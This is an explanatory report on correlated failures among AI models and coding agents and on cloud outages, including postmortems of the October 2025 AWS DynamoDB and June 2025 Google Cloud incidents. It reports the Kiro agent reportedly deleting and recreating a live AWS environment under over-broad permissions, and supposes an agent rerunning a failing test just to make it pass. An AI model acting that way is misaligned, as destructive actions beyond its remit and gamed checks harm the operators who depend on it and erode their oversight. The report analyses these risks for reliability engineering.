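Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of 12,032 questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. Comparing with random choice somewhat overstates the problem, because a question often has one tempting wrong answer that would also fool many people.

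Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and design. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier on multiple-choice questions, so it's not clear how far the trend applies to agents that can run tools and inspect the results.

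A second model is unlikely to repeat most of the package names that a first model invents, but it may repeat some. In Spracklen and colleagues' data, 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with five newer models from four companies. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 104 of the invented names came from all five. An attacker who registered one of those 104 names could reach users of every model in the study. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

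Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models raised the share of the possible improvement achieved on contest problems from 27% to 44%. But the most reliable pair of models got 97% of problems right by voting, while the better of the two got 98% alone. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore lower accuracy.

Even a large mix of different models can share some failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models in one test missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only half as many failures shared by all 67. The answer key may have been wrong for some of the 17, but the result suggests that the risk for a large group shouldn't be estimated from pairs alone.

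The number of vendors is also a poor measure of variety. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that failures were less correlated when a copy was replaced with a different model, but choosing that model from another vendor did not reliably reduce the correlation further. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends testing how models fail instead of counting companies or model families. A company choosing a reviewer could do this by running candidate pairs of models on its own past mistakes and picking the pair that misses the fewest in common.

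### Human programmers also fail together

Software engineers argued about shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on each output. The method is most promising if the teams' mistakes are independent.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked without communicating, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than independence would produce. The same team later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, many of them in difficult geometry.

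Algirdas Avižienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the students had not followed the strict development process that the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested whether separately written programs fail independently, not whether voting is useful. Les Hatton later argued that voting can be worthwhile even when failures overlap. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller argued that teams could reduce the overlap by using deliberately different methods. The objection about process is a fair reason not to apply the result to every N-version project, but it doesn't justify assuming that failures are independent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown mathematically that if some inputs are harder than others for everyone, even isolated teams will tend to fail on the same ones.

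In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million further inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

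Geometry was again the main cause. One part of the task is to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages.

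Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they present as strong support for the method. However, a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first average. Without it, the average would be 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. At least one group in twenty still failed on 419 inputs, because two of its programs were wrong on each of them.

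Human engineers already make shared mistakes, but replacing them with agents could make the problem larger, because far more companies can use the same model than can employ the same engineer.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a backup helps when it can share a fault with the original. Let p be the chance that one copy fails. A share β of those failures comes from faults that hit every copy, and the rest strike each copy separately. The chance that all k copies fail is then about

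βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

The first term represents the shared fault, and the second is the chance that every copy happens to have a separate fault at the same time.

For illustration, k = 3 could represent an author and two reviewers who all miss the same danger, with p = 0.001. These values are not measured. If β = 0, the chance that all three miss it is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. If β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.0001 and the other term is less than a billionth, so the total is about one in ten thousand, which is 100,000 times as high.

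| Share of faults that hit every copy (β) | Chance that all three copies fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding more copies barely changes the results in the rows where β is above zero. Ten reviewers with β = 0.1 would still all fail on about one in ten thousand changes, because the shared term does not depend on k. Only a lower p or a lower β would reduce that rate much.

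The same formula applies to separate companies that use one model. If 500 companies each make the change, an average of 0.5 companies fail per round, whatever β is. With a higher β, more of those failures happen in rare rounds in which every company fails at once. This is much worse for a cloud provider than failures spread over time, because all the affected customers need help, and perhaps replacement servers, on the same day. One advantage is that a mistake that recurs in the same form is easier to block with a single policy rule once someone has reported it.

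The model is crude because it includes only faults that hit either every copy or just one. In Spracklen and colleagues' repeated runs, most invented names came back either every time or never, which is fairly close to that pattern. Mistakes that depend on local context would fall in between, because they would affect only the companies whose repositories lack a warning.

For a Terraform change, any value of β is a guess. In one version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment with three voting agents, two copies of the same model both failed on about 84% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. That would put β near 0.9, but the tasks were artificial and this small model often failed them. Copies could share fewer of the rare mistakes that matter most on a live platform if those mistakes are random slips, or more of them if they come from unusual situations that the training text didn't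 cover.

The infrastructure benchmarks offer only hints. In Vargas and colleagues' study, most failed plans had the same fault, a variable without a value. Ding and colleagues found at least ten tasks that seven models all failed, though perhaps in different ways. Researchers could test this directly, at little cost, by giving one model the orders repository and the encryption request a hundred times and counting how many of the plans would delete the database. Repeating the test with other models and other instruction files would show how much of the overlap comes from the weights and how much from the context.

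## Cloud outages in which AI tools were implicated

The closest public parallel to the encryption example is a December 2025 outage at AWS. A cost-tracking service went down in one Chinese region after Amazon's Kiro agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt the service's environment. Amazon denies that AI was the cause. People also suspected AI, on thinner evidence, in a week of problems at Amazon's online shop in March 2026 and a series of outages that November that hit Microsoft, US air traffic control and several others.

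### The Cost Explorer interruption

The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The exact day isn't public, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives an approximate date of 15 December.

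According to the newspaper, Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. None of these reports explains what Kiro was trying to fix, what the "environment" contained or why restoring it took 13 hours. If the environment held running servers, the sequence would resemble a Terraform replacement.

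In a correction published the same month, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is the set of permissions a person or program acts under. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Amazon called the event extremely limited because it affected only one service, in one of 39 regions, and did not affect compute, storage, databases or AI services. It said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company also told reporters that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

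Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed in one mainland China region in December, that someone was using an AI tool at the time, and that the permissions were too wide. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". The missing second approval is also consistent with Amazon's account, given the peer-review rule that followed. In its correction, Amazon doesn't confirm the other details. It calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration and doesn't mention a deletion.

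Amazon is right that a narrower role would have blocked the deletion, whoever requested it, but the broader role doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon has given no figures on how often agents and engineers with the same excessive permissions delete a live environment, and without them one can't judge whether AI made the outage more likely. Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but doesn't specify whether someone had switched the request off or had approved the deletion.

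The Decoder argues that adding safeguards after the incident casts some doubt on the claim of simple user error. This inference is weak, because a company would also add peer review after a purely human mistake.

### The incident involving Amazon Q Developer

Very little is public about the second incident the Financial Times reported. According to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, three employees said that Amazon Q Developer, a chatbot that helps engineers write code, had played a part in an earlier outage of a different system. The newspaper reported that the engineers didn't need a second approval in this case either.

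Amazon first told the newspaper that the event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its correction, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon. The reports don't give a date or duration, name the system, or explain what Q Developer did. An engineer may have copied a bad suggestion, or the tool may have made a change itself. There is too little detail to count the event as a second AWS outage caused by an agent.

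### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for about six hours, and customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of four highest-severity incidents in a single week. The outages affected Amazon's shop rather than the control plane that AWS customers use, and Amazon says AWS was not involved.

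The case against AI rests mainly on a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" whose features included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note also listed new uses of generative AI, for which Amazon had not yet fully worked out safeguards, as a contributing factor. Roytburg adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions. The deletion proves little, since Amazon could have removed the line because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

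Amazon published another correction on 11 March, according to Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). In that post, Amazon says that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

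Even by Amazon's account, the wiki case shows how agents could make the same mistake by relying on the same outdated documentation. An engineer who follows an agent's mistaken advice makes the change by hand, so the change would be left out of a count of agent-written changes even though an agent contributed to it.

The approval rules that followed are less clear. The Financial Times reported, from the same briefing note, that AI-assisted changes would need senior sign-off, but Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

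NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. That rule is consistent with Amazon's denial if it covers every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped write it. NDTV also links one of the outages to Q, Amazon's coding assistant. If Amazon is right that AI played a part in only one outage, that outage was presumably the wiki case.

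### The November 2026 outages

In mid-November 2026, people in the United States lost access to email, flights and bank accounts within a few days, and many blamed AI agents. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages.

The organisations gave separate explanations. The table draws on Walker's account, Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026), and outages.live's *AWS* (2026), a page tracking one AWS incident.

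| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and related services worldwide, for almost 24 hours | An old software defect, extra traffic and reduced capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The air traffic control network, which halted departures nationwide | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
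| 15 November | AWS | Connections in the Northern Virginia region | Under investigation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some banking services | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Applications for pilots, for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | An internal network for classified information | A technical problem, with no details |

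The AWS incident also affected Kiro and a sign-in service, so a regional fault can leave engineers without the agent they might want to use for the repair.

Microsoft has given the fullest explanation. The fault was in its gateway servers, which carry traffic to Microsoft 365 services such as Outlook and Teams. In July 2026, Microsoft began releasing a defective fix for these servers. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying that the update spread worldwide over several weeks under the company's safe deployment process. It then ran for more than three months without trouble.

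The defect made tasks on a server queue for the same internal resource, and under heavy load the server stopped responding. Newer machines with more processor cores were affected most, but Microsoft had load-tested mainly on weaker hardware. On 12 November, Teams traffic moved onto the gateways that also served email, while almost 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service. About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), this combination would have been within normal operating limits without the defect.

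As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed too. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point, and that the barriers meant to keep a failure inside one group of servers didn't hold. The outage therefore combined a common-cause fault, present in gateways around the world, with an overload that triggered it in one server after another.

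Microsoft said during the outage that the cause was "not related to cyber or AI". El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) says the company's post-incident report also ruled out the use of AI tools. Outsiders can't check how Microsoft's engineers wrote the July fix, but a detailed explanation with no role for AI is better evidence of the cause than the timing of the outages.

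Old telecommunications equipment at the FAA became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. International Business Times' *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that a contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites under investigation. The agency counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", although investigators had not yet found the root cause.

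The number of outages may not have been unusual. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. Walker also reports that there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. The two figures are compatible because one failure of a service as widely used as Outlook can produce a huge number of complaints.

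Two experts Walker interviewed interpreted the outages differently. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, said organisations were running complex systems faster and more cheaply while cutting cross-checks, tests and safeguards. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, said the outages had little in common. She saw them as cascading failures of a kind engineers have known for decades, unrelated to writing or shipping code with AI. She compared them to a broken traffic light at a busy junction, where cars back up, drivers turn into side streets and soon the whole area is gridlocked.

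Fong-Jones's description closely fits the Microsoft outage. Woods's concern about testing also fits part of it, because the load tests missed the defect, but nothing in Lamanna's account suggests that Microsoft had cut those tests to save time or money.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said officials had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the disruptions came from companies patching security flaws on a "much larger scale" than before. Deutscher explains that AI models have found thousands of such flaws in recent months, which leaves engineers less time to prepare each patch. That pressure is plausible in general, but the published causes give little evidence that it led to these disruptions. Microsoft's defect arrived in a fix, but not necessarily a security patch, and the FAA's investigators were looking at newly installed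 equipment.

Another possible explanation is the time of year. Rands in Repose's *Is Everything Broken?* points out that companies make many complex changes in the two or three weeks before Black Friday to prepare for the extra traffic. It also blames layoffs for removing people who knew how systems worked but had never written it down.

### The size of the incidents linked to AI

No company, official or news report cited here attributes a region-wide cloud outage to a change an agent wrote. The largest cloud interruption they link to an agent is the failure of Cost Explorer in one region. Amazon's six-hour shop outage affected far more people, but Amazon has not said whether it was the incident that involved the AI tool.

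Outage statistics don't show whether agents have caused more failures than this. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that recorded 18 major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and the network company Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026. The tracker has recorded 62 since January 2020, so the previous six years had 44, or about seven a year. The rise coincides with the spread of AI agents, but the clouds have also grown and the tracker may have become more thorough. It lists three Azure outages for 2026 and attributes one to a power or cooling failure, one to lightning and one to a "software bug or automation failure". That last category could include an agent's mistake without anyone outside the company knowing.

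Small incidents are even harder to count. The Cost Explorer interruption became public about two months later because employees talked to a newspaper, and it was far too small for AWS's own list of major events. There could be many others like it. Large incidents may also be absent because agents are limited in what they can do, since some providers still require a person to approve critical operations. If so, their absence is a poor guide to what will happen once agents have wider permissions.

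The Cost Explorer case also involved one agent making one change. None of these incidents shows many copies of a model making the same wrong change, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Large failures of ordinary automation, like the one that started the AWS outage of October 2025, are better evidence of how far such a mistake could spread.

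## The AWS outage of October 2025

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's automation removed the network addresses of DynamoDB, its database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Customers couldn't reach the database there for almost three hours. Many other AWS services keep their own records in DynamoDB, and the region did not fully recover until the next afternoon. New Relic's *AWS outage why o11y is non negotiable* counts more than 140 affected services.

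On the first day, Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) attributed the outage to an error in an early-morning software update to DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a defect already present in DynamoDB's automation and mentions no such update. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later gave a more detailed account in a conference talk, available as a machine-made transcript titled *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Neither the summary nor the talk lists AI among the causes.

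### The Planner and the Enactors

To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name, or endpoint, in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numeric address. That address belongs to a load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and their capacity keeps changing, so AWS uses software to update the DNS entries.

One part of this software, the Planner, monitors the load balancers and writes plans, which are text files listing which load balancers should receive traffic and in what proportions. The other part, the Enactor, applies the plans by sending changes to Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors in three availability zones, all doing the same work, so that updates continue if a zone fails. This design resembles reconciliation in Kubernetes, with the plan as the declared state.

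For each new plan, an Enactor builds a complete set of DNS records and then points the endpoint at it. Before starting, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. After finishing, it deletes plans that are much older than its own, because Route 53 limits how many records it can hold.

The Enactors take turns changing an endpoint by using a lock, which is a DNS text record that names the Enactor currently allowed to make changes. Any other Enactor has to wait and try again. According to Howard, other AWS teams that use this design keep their locks in DynamoDB, but a system meant to repair DynamoDB couldn't depend on it. Each endpoint has its own lock. The team decided against using one lock for all endpoints because it would make an already complex system harder to understand.

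### The race condition

A race condition is a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. In the sequence below, A and B are two of the three Enactors, and Howard made up the plan numbers for illustration.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts work.
2. A fails several times in a row to get a lock and falls behind. Meanwhile, the Planner keeps writing newer plans.
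3. Enactor B picks up plan 145, applies it to every endpoint and starts its clean-up.
4. A gets the lock for the main regional endpoint and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It doesn't repeat the check from step 1.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is far out of date. The endpoint now points at records that no longer exist, so a lookup returns no addresses.

In its summary, AWS said only that Enactor A had "unusually high delays", wording that Howard later called too ambiguous. Enactors often fail to get a lock, but the failures are normally spread evenly across all three. This time, one of them kept failing.

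*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the sequence in a formal model, a mathematical description of a system that a computer can search for bad orderings of events. The fault could not occur when the model treated an Enactor's work as one uninterrupted action, but it appeared when the author split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. The post calls this a time-of-check to time-of-update flaw, because the result of the check was out of date by the time A acted on it. It also says AWS split the work for speed. But according to Howard, the team didn't care how fast the Enactors worked as a group, and ran three only so that one would always make progress.

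The next plan should have repaired the endpoint soon afterward. But whenever an Enactor switches an endpoint to a new plan, it also updates a rollback record to point to the plan being replaced, so that engineers can return to the last known good configuration. Route 53 makes both changes or neither. With the active plan deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code couldn't handle that, so every later update failed, whichever Enactor tried it. Howard says the outage would still have been very large without this second fault, but AWS would have recovered very quickly.

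Engineers had to restore the records themselves. Hundreds of alarms went off for Howard's team alone, and they needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of their repair tools relied on the Enactor, which had broken. The DNS records had long machine-generated names that were hard for tired engineers to tell apart. By 12:38 AM the engineers had identified the DNS fault, and by 2:25 AM they had restored the addresses. Some customers waited until 2:40 AM because DNS servers along the way had stored the empty answer.

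### From DynamoDB to the rest of the region

The table uses the times in AWS's summary. They are in Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia.

| What was affected | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 PM | 2:40 AM | 2 h 52 min |
| Renewal of leases on physical servers | 2:25 AM | 5:28 AM | 3 h 3 min |
| Network configuration for new servers | 5:28 AM | 10:36 AM | 5 h 8 min |
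| Some network load balancers | 5:30 AM | 2:09 PM | 8 h 39 min |
| EC2 server launches | 11:48 PM | 1:50 PM | 14 h 2 min |
| Container services, including managed Kubernetes | 11:45 PM | 2:20 PM | 14 h 35 min |
| The last Redshift clusters | 11:47 PM | 4:05 AM on 21 October | 28 h 18 min |

A management system holds a lease on each physical server that hosts EC2's virtual servers, and renews it by checking in with the server every few minutes. These checks use DynamoDB, so they stopped at 11:48 PM and the leases gradually expired. The virtual servers kept running, but EC2 does not start new ones on a physical server without a lease. Customers who tried to launch servers got an "insufficient capacity" error, even though the physical servers were there.

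When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew leases across the region at once. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The system was working constantly but could make no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, some of whom work at AWS, analyse a simpler case in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025). A server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. If a client gets no answer within nine seconds, it sends the request again, up to three times. Normally the server keeps up. But once 100 requests are waiting, a new one waits about ten seconds, so its client sends it again. The server then spends time on requests whose clients have stopped waiting, while the repeats make the queue longer. If every request used all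 its retries, the server would receive 38 requests a second instead of 9.5.

In the simulation, traffic rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal. The queue was still full ten minutes later. When Alvaro and colleagues limited new requests to 8 a second after the rise, the queue emptied quickly.

Researchers call this a metastable failure, one that continues after its original cause is gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study that classed at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade as metastable. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), incident reports repeatedly show that only drastic measures, such as restarting a system or cutting off its communication, end such a failure.

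AWS eventually did much the same, but its engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures first. At 4:14 AM, they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the management system, which cleared their queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later.

The restored leases allowed launches to resume, but a new server also needs a network configuration before other machines can reach it. The system that distributes these configurations had hours of delayed changes to work through, and by 6:21 AM it was falling behind. Customers could start a server and find that it had no working connection.

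These unfinished servers disrupted AWS's network load balancers. A separate system checks the health of the load balancers and the servers behind them, and takes unhealthy ones out of service. It added new servers before their network configuration arrived, so they failed their checks. The system removed them, then restored them when a later check succeeded. These constant changes overloaded the system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic transfer of traffic away from whole availability zones. This took healthy load balancers out of service and left some customers without enough capacity.

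Farahbakhsh and colleagues write that metastable failures arise when self-correcting parts disturb one another. They give the example of a gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. AWS's load balancers behaved similarly, although the paper doesn't analyze this outage. At 9:36 AM, engineers turned off the automatic transfers and the connection errors stopped. They turned the transfers back on at 2:09 PM, so AWS gives that time as the end of the load balancer problem.

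Services further down the dependency chain failed more than once. Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, had mostly recovered after DynamoDB returned. At 7:04 AM, the load balancer fault disrupted it again, and callers heard busy tones or silence. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, lost some of its servers to failed health checks and couldn't replace them while EC2 launches were limited.

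Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, took the longest to recover. When the login credentials on one of its machines expire, automation replaces the machine. During the outage, the automation began these replacements but couldn't launch the new servers, so customers couldn't query the affected clusters. AWS restored the last of these clusters more than a day after DynamoDB failed.

### How much of the delay came from the original fault

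AWS says the event lasted from 11:48 PM to 2:20 PM the next day, and DynamoDB was unreachable for about a fifth of that time. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts the total at more than 15 hours because it counts until 3:01 PM, when AWS announced that all services were back to normal.

ThousandEyes attributes the outage's length to a series of stages that had to happen in order, and says that rushing them would probably have caused new failures. This explains part of the delay, since EC2 can't launch anything on a physical server until that server has a lease. But a rehearsed procedure might have saved much of the 109 minutes between the return of DynamoDB's addresses and the restarts that ended the congestive collapse.

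An agent's mistake could cause a similar delay. An engineer who reverses a bad change within minutes may still face hours of expired leases and queued work. The backlog also complicates automatic repair, because an agent that keeps retrying failed launches adds to the queue when it should be sending less work.

### What crossed regional boundaries

AWS's other regions had their own copies of DynamoDB, which kept working. Some customers in those regions still had problems because a few functions depended on Northern Virginia.

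Until 1:25 AM, customers outside the region got errors when they signed in to the AWS console with an account's root login, or through a company login system that used AWS's main sign-in address. Redshift customers in every region who logged in with credentials from AWS's identity service, IAM, couldn't run queries until 1:20 AM. Wherever their data was, Redshift looked up their user groups through an IAM interface in Northern Virginia, which AWS calls a defect. This didn't affect customers whose Redshift logins were stored in the cluster.

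*AWS DNS error hits DynamoDB, causing problems for multiple services and customers* (Sayer, 2025) quotes an AWS warning from that night that changes to IAM and DynamoDB's global tables might also be affected. Global tables keep copies of a database in several regions. According to AWS's later summary, customers could still use their copies in other regions, but changes took longer to travel to and from Northern Virginia.

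AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but customers still couldn't open or view support cases. The site relies on a system that holds account information. AWS had built the site to bypass that system if it stopped responding. During the outage, the system gave invalid responses instead, which didn't trigger the bypass, so the site used them and turned away legitimate customers.

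EC2 servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout the outage, as static stability predicts. But a shop whose software stored its orders in DynamoDB could do little with them until DynamoDB came back.

### How AWS fixed the automation

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. Howard says the team finished this at 5:38 AM, when it knew there was a race condition but not exactly what it was. Every region ran the same system, so any of them could have failed in the same way. The defect was a common-cause fault, but it led to a failure in only one region, where the timing was unlucky.

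With the automation off, the existing DNS entries did not change. The Friday Deploy's *Demystifying the postmortem from Monday's AWS outage* suggested that this could affect DynamoDB's ability to scale. Howard later said that the team couldn't necessarily add capacity during that period, but that it plans capacity weeks or months ahead and could wait. The team had a tested fix by 22 October, released it to one region by 24 October and had it running in all regions by 28 October.

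Engineers investigating the outage gave the assistant Amazon Q three sets of logs and the code, and it identified a failure at 11:49:33 PM. The outage had begun at 11:48, so Q had found an effect of the fault rather than its cause. Its answer still narrowed the search enough for engineers to work out the sequence of events. An agent with permission to make repairs might have acted on that first answer.

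Q then helped the team build a formal model of the system. The model showed that the original design was sound and that the code had drifted from it. Some of the differences Q found between the model and the code were deliberate simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race condition. Engineers later reran the comparison to check that the fix had worked.

In its summary, AWS also promised changes to the services that had failed later:

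- a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a transfer
- tests of how EC2's lease system recovers
- limits on incoming network changes that depend on the length of the queue

Howard says AWS plans a larger design change that would give each DynamoDB cell its own DNS system. Cells are separate copies of the service that each serve some of the customers. AWS had already been dividing DynamoDB into cells, but on the day of the outage the DNS system still covered the whole region. After the change, a similar fault should affect only one cell, although customers have to update their software before AWS can finish the move.

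### What an agent's change could do in a shared service

The October outage began when a single endpoint lost its addresses, and it spread because so many other systems relied on that endpoint. Unlike the case of the five hundred identical database edits, it didn't require the same mistake to be repeated. When an agent works on a service like DynamoDB, the number of systems that depend on the service matters much more than the chance that other copies of the agent would make the same mistake.

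Ordinary review could easily miss a change of this kind. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the failure came from a combination of five features meant to improve reliability, each sensible by itself: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Small later changes to the code introduced the race condition, so a formal model built at the design stage wouldn't have caught it. AWS hasn't said who made those changes or when, but an agent asked for a small improvement to the clean-up could make a similar change that would look reasonable to a reviewer.

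Tests might not help either. Howard says a test of this code could run a million times without producing the order of events that causes the failure. If the test did fail once, an engineer might assume a temporary glitch and run it again, and an agent told to get the tests to pass could do the same.

A preview like a Terraform plan would not have helped either, since plans 110 and 145 were both valid. A rule that an endpoint must never lose all its addresses could have stopped the failure, but only if it applied to the clean-up as well as to new plans.

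The number of changes also mattered. Most new plans made routine adjustments to capacity or traffic that could have waited, and Howard says the race condition would never have surfaced with fewer plans. Agents could therefore increase this risk even if all their changes were correct, because more frequent changes give hidden timing faults more chances to appear.

A long record of reliability is weak evidence that a system has no such faults. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Roman Siewko, a DevOps consultant, who put availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. The one-year figure equals about 14 hours of downtime, so this outage would account for nearly all of it. An agent that had worked on the system for the eleven months before the outage would have had an excellent record.

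A customer's agent can't edit DynamoDB's DNS system, so a mistake there would have to come from AWS's own engineers or agents. But many companies have a smaller shared dependency of their own, such as a sign-in service that all their applications use. An agent with permission to change that service could take down every application with a single edit.

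## Two 2025 outages in which bad configuration was copied worldwide

The race condition behind the AWS outage existed in every region but caused a failure in only one. Two other outages in 2025 were worldwide. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields crashed a control-plane service in every Google Cloud region. On 29 October, customer settings that had passed every health check crashed servers around the world in Azure Front Door, the network that carries traffic to many websites run by Microsoft and its customers.

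Google and Microsoft both had a process for releasing changes in stages. Google's bad policy didn't go through that process, while Microsoft's bad settings went through it and caused crashes only afterwards. Neither company lists AI among the causes.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

When a customer's software sends Google Cloud a request, such as to store a file, a program called Service Control first checks the request against Google's policies. One check is whether the customer is within its quota, the limit on how much of a service it may use. If Service Control is down, the request fails even when the storage system is healthy. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), by Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on the outage in full.

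Each region runs its own Service Control, which reads policies from a database in that region. But quotas apply to a customer worldwide, so Google copies any policy change to every region's database. Every region's Service Control therefore received the same data within seconds.

On 29 May, Google began releasing a new version of Service Control with additional quota checks. The release went region by region and nothing failed, because the new code ran only for a kind of policy that nobody had yet created. The rollout therefore tested the software's existing functions but not the new checks.

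That check had no error handling, so the whole program crashed if a value it looked for was missing. It also had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own. Google says a flag would have exposed the problem in staging. That would have required someone to try a policy with a blank field, but even without such a test, a flag would have limited the crash to the places where the new check was on.

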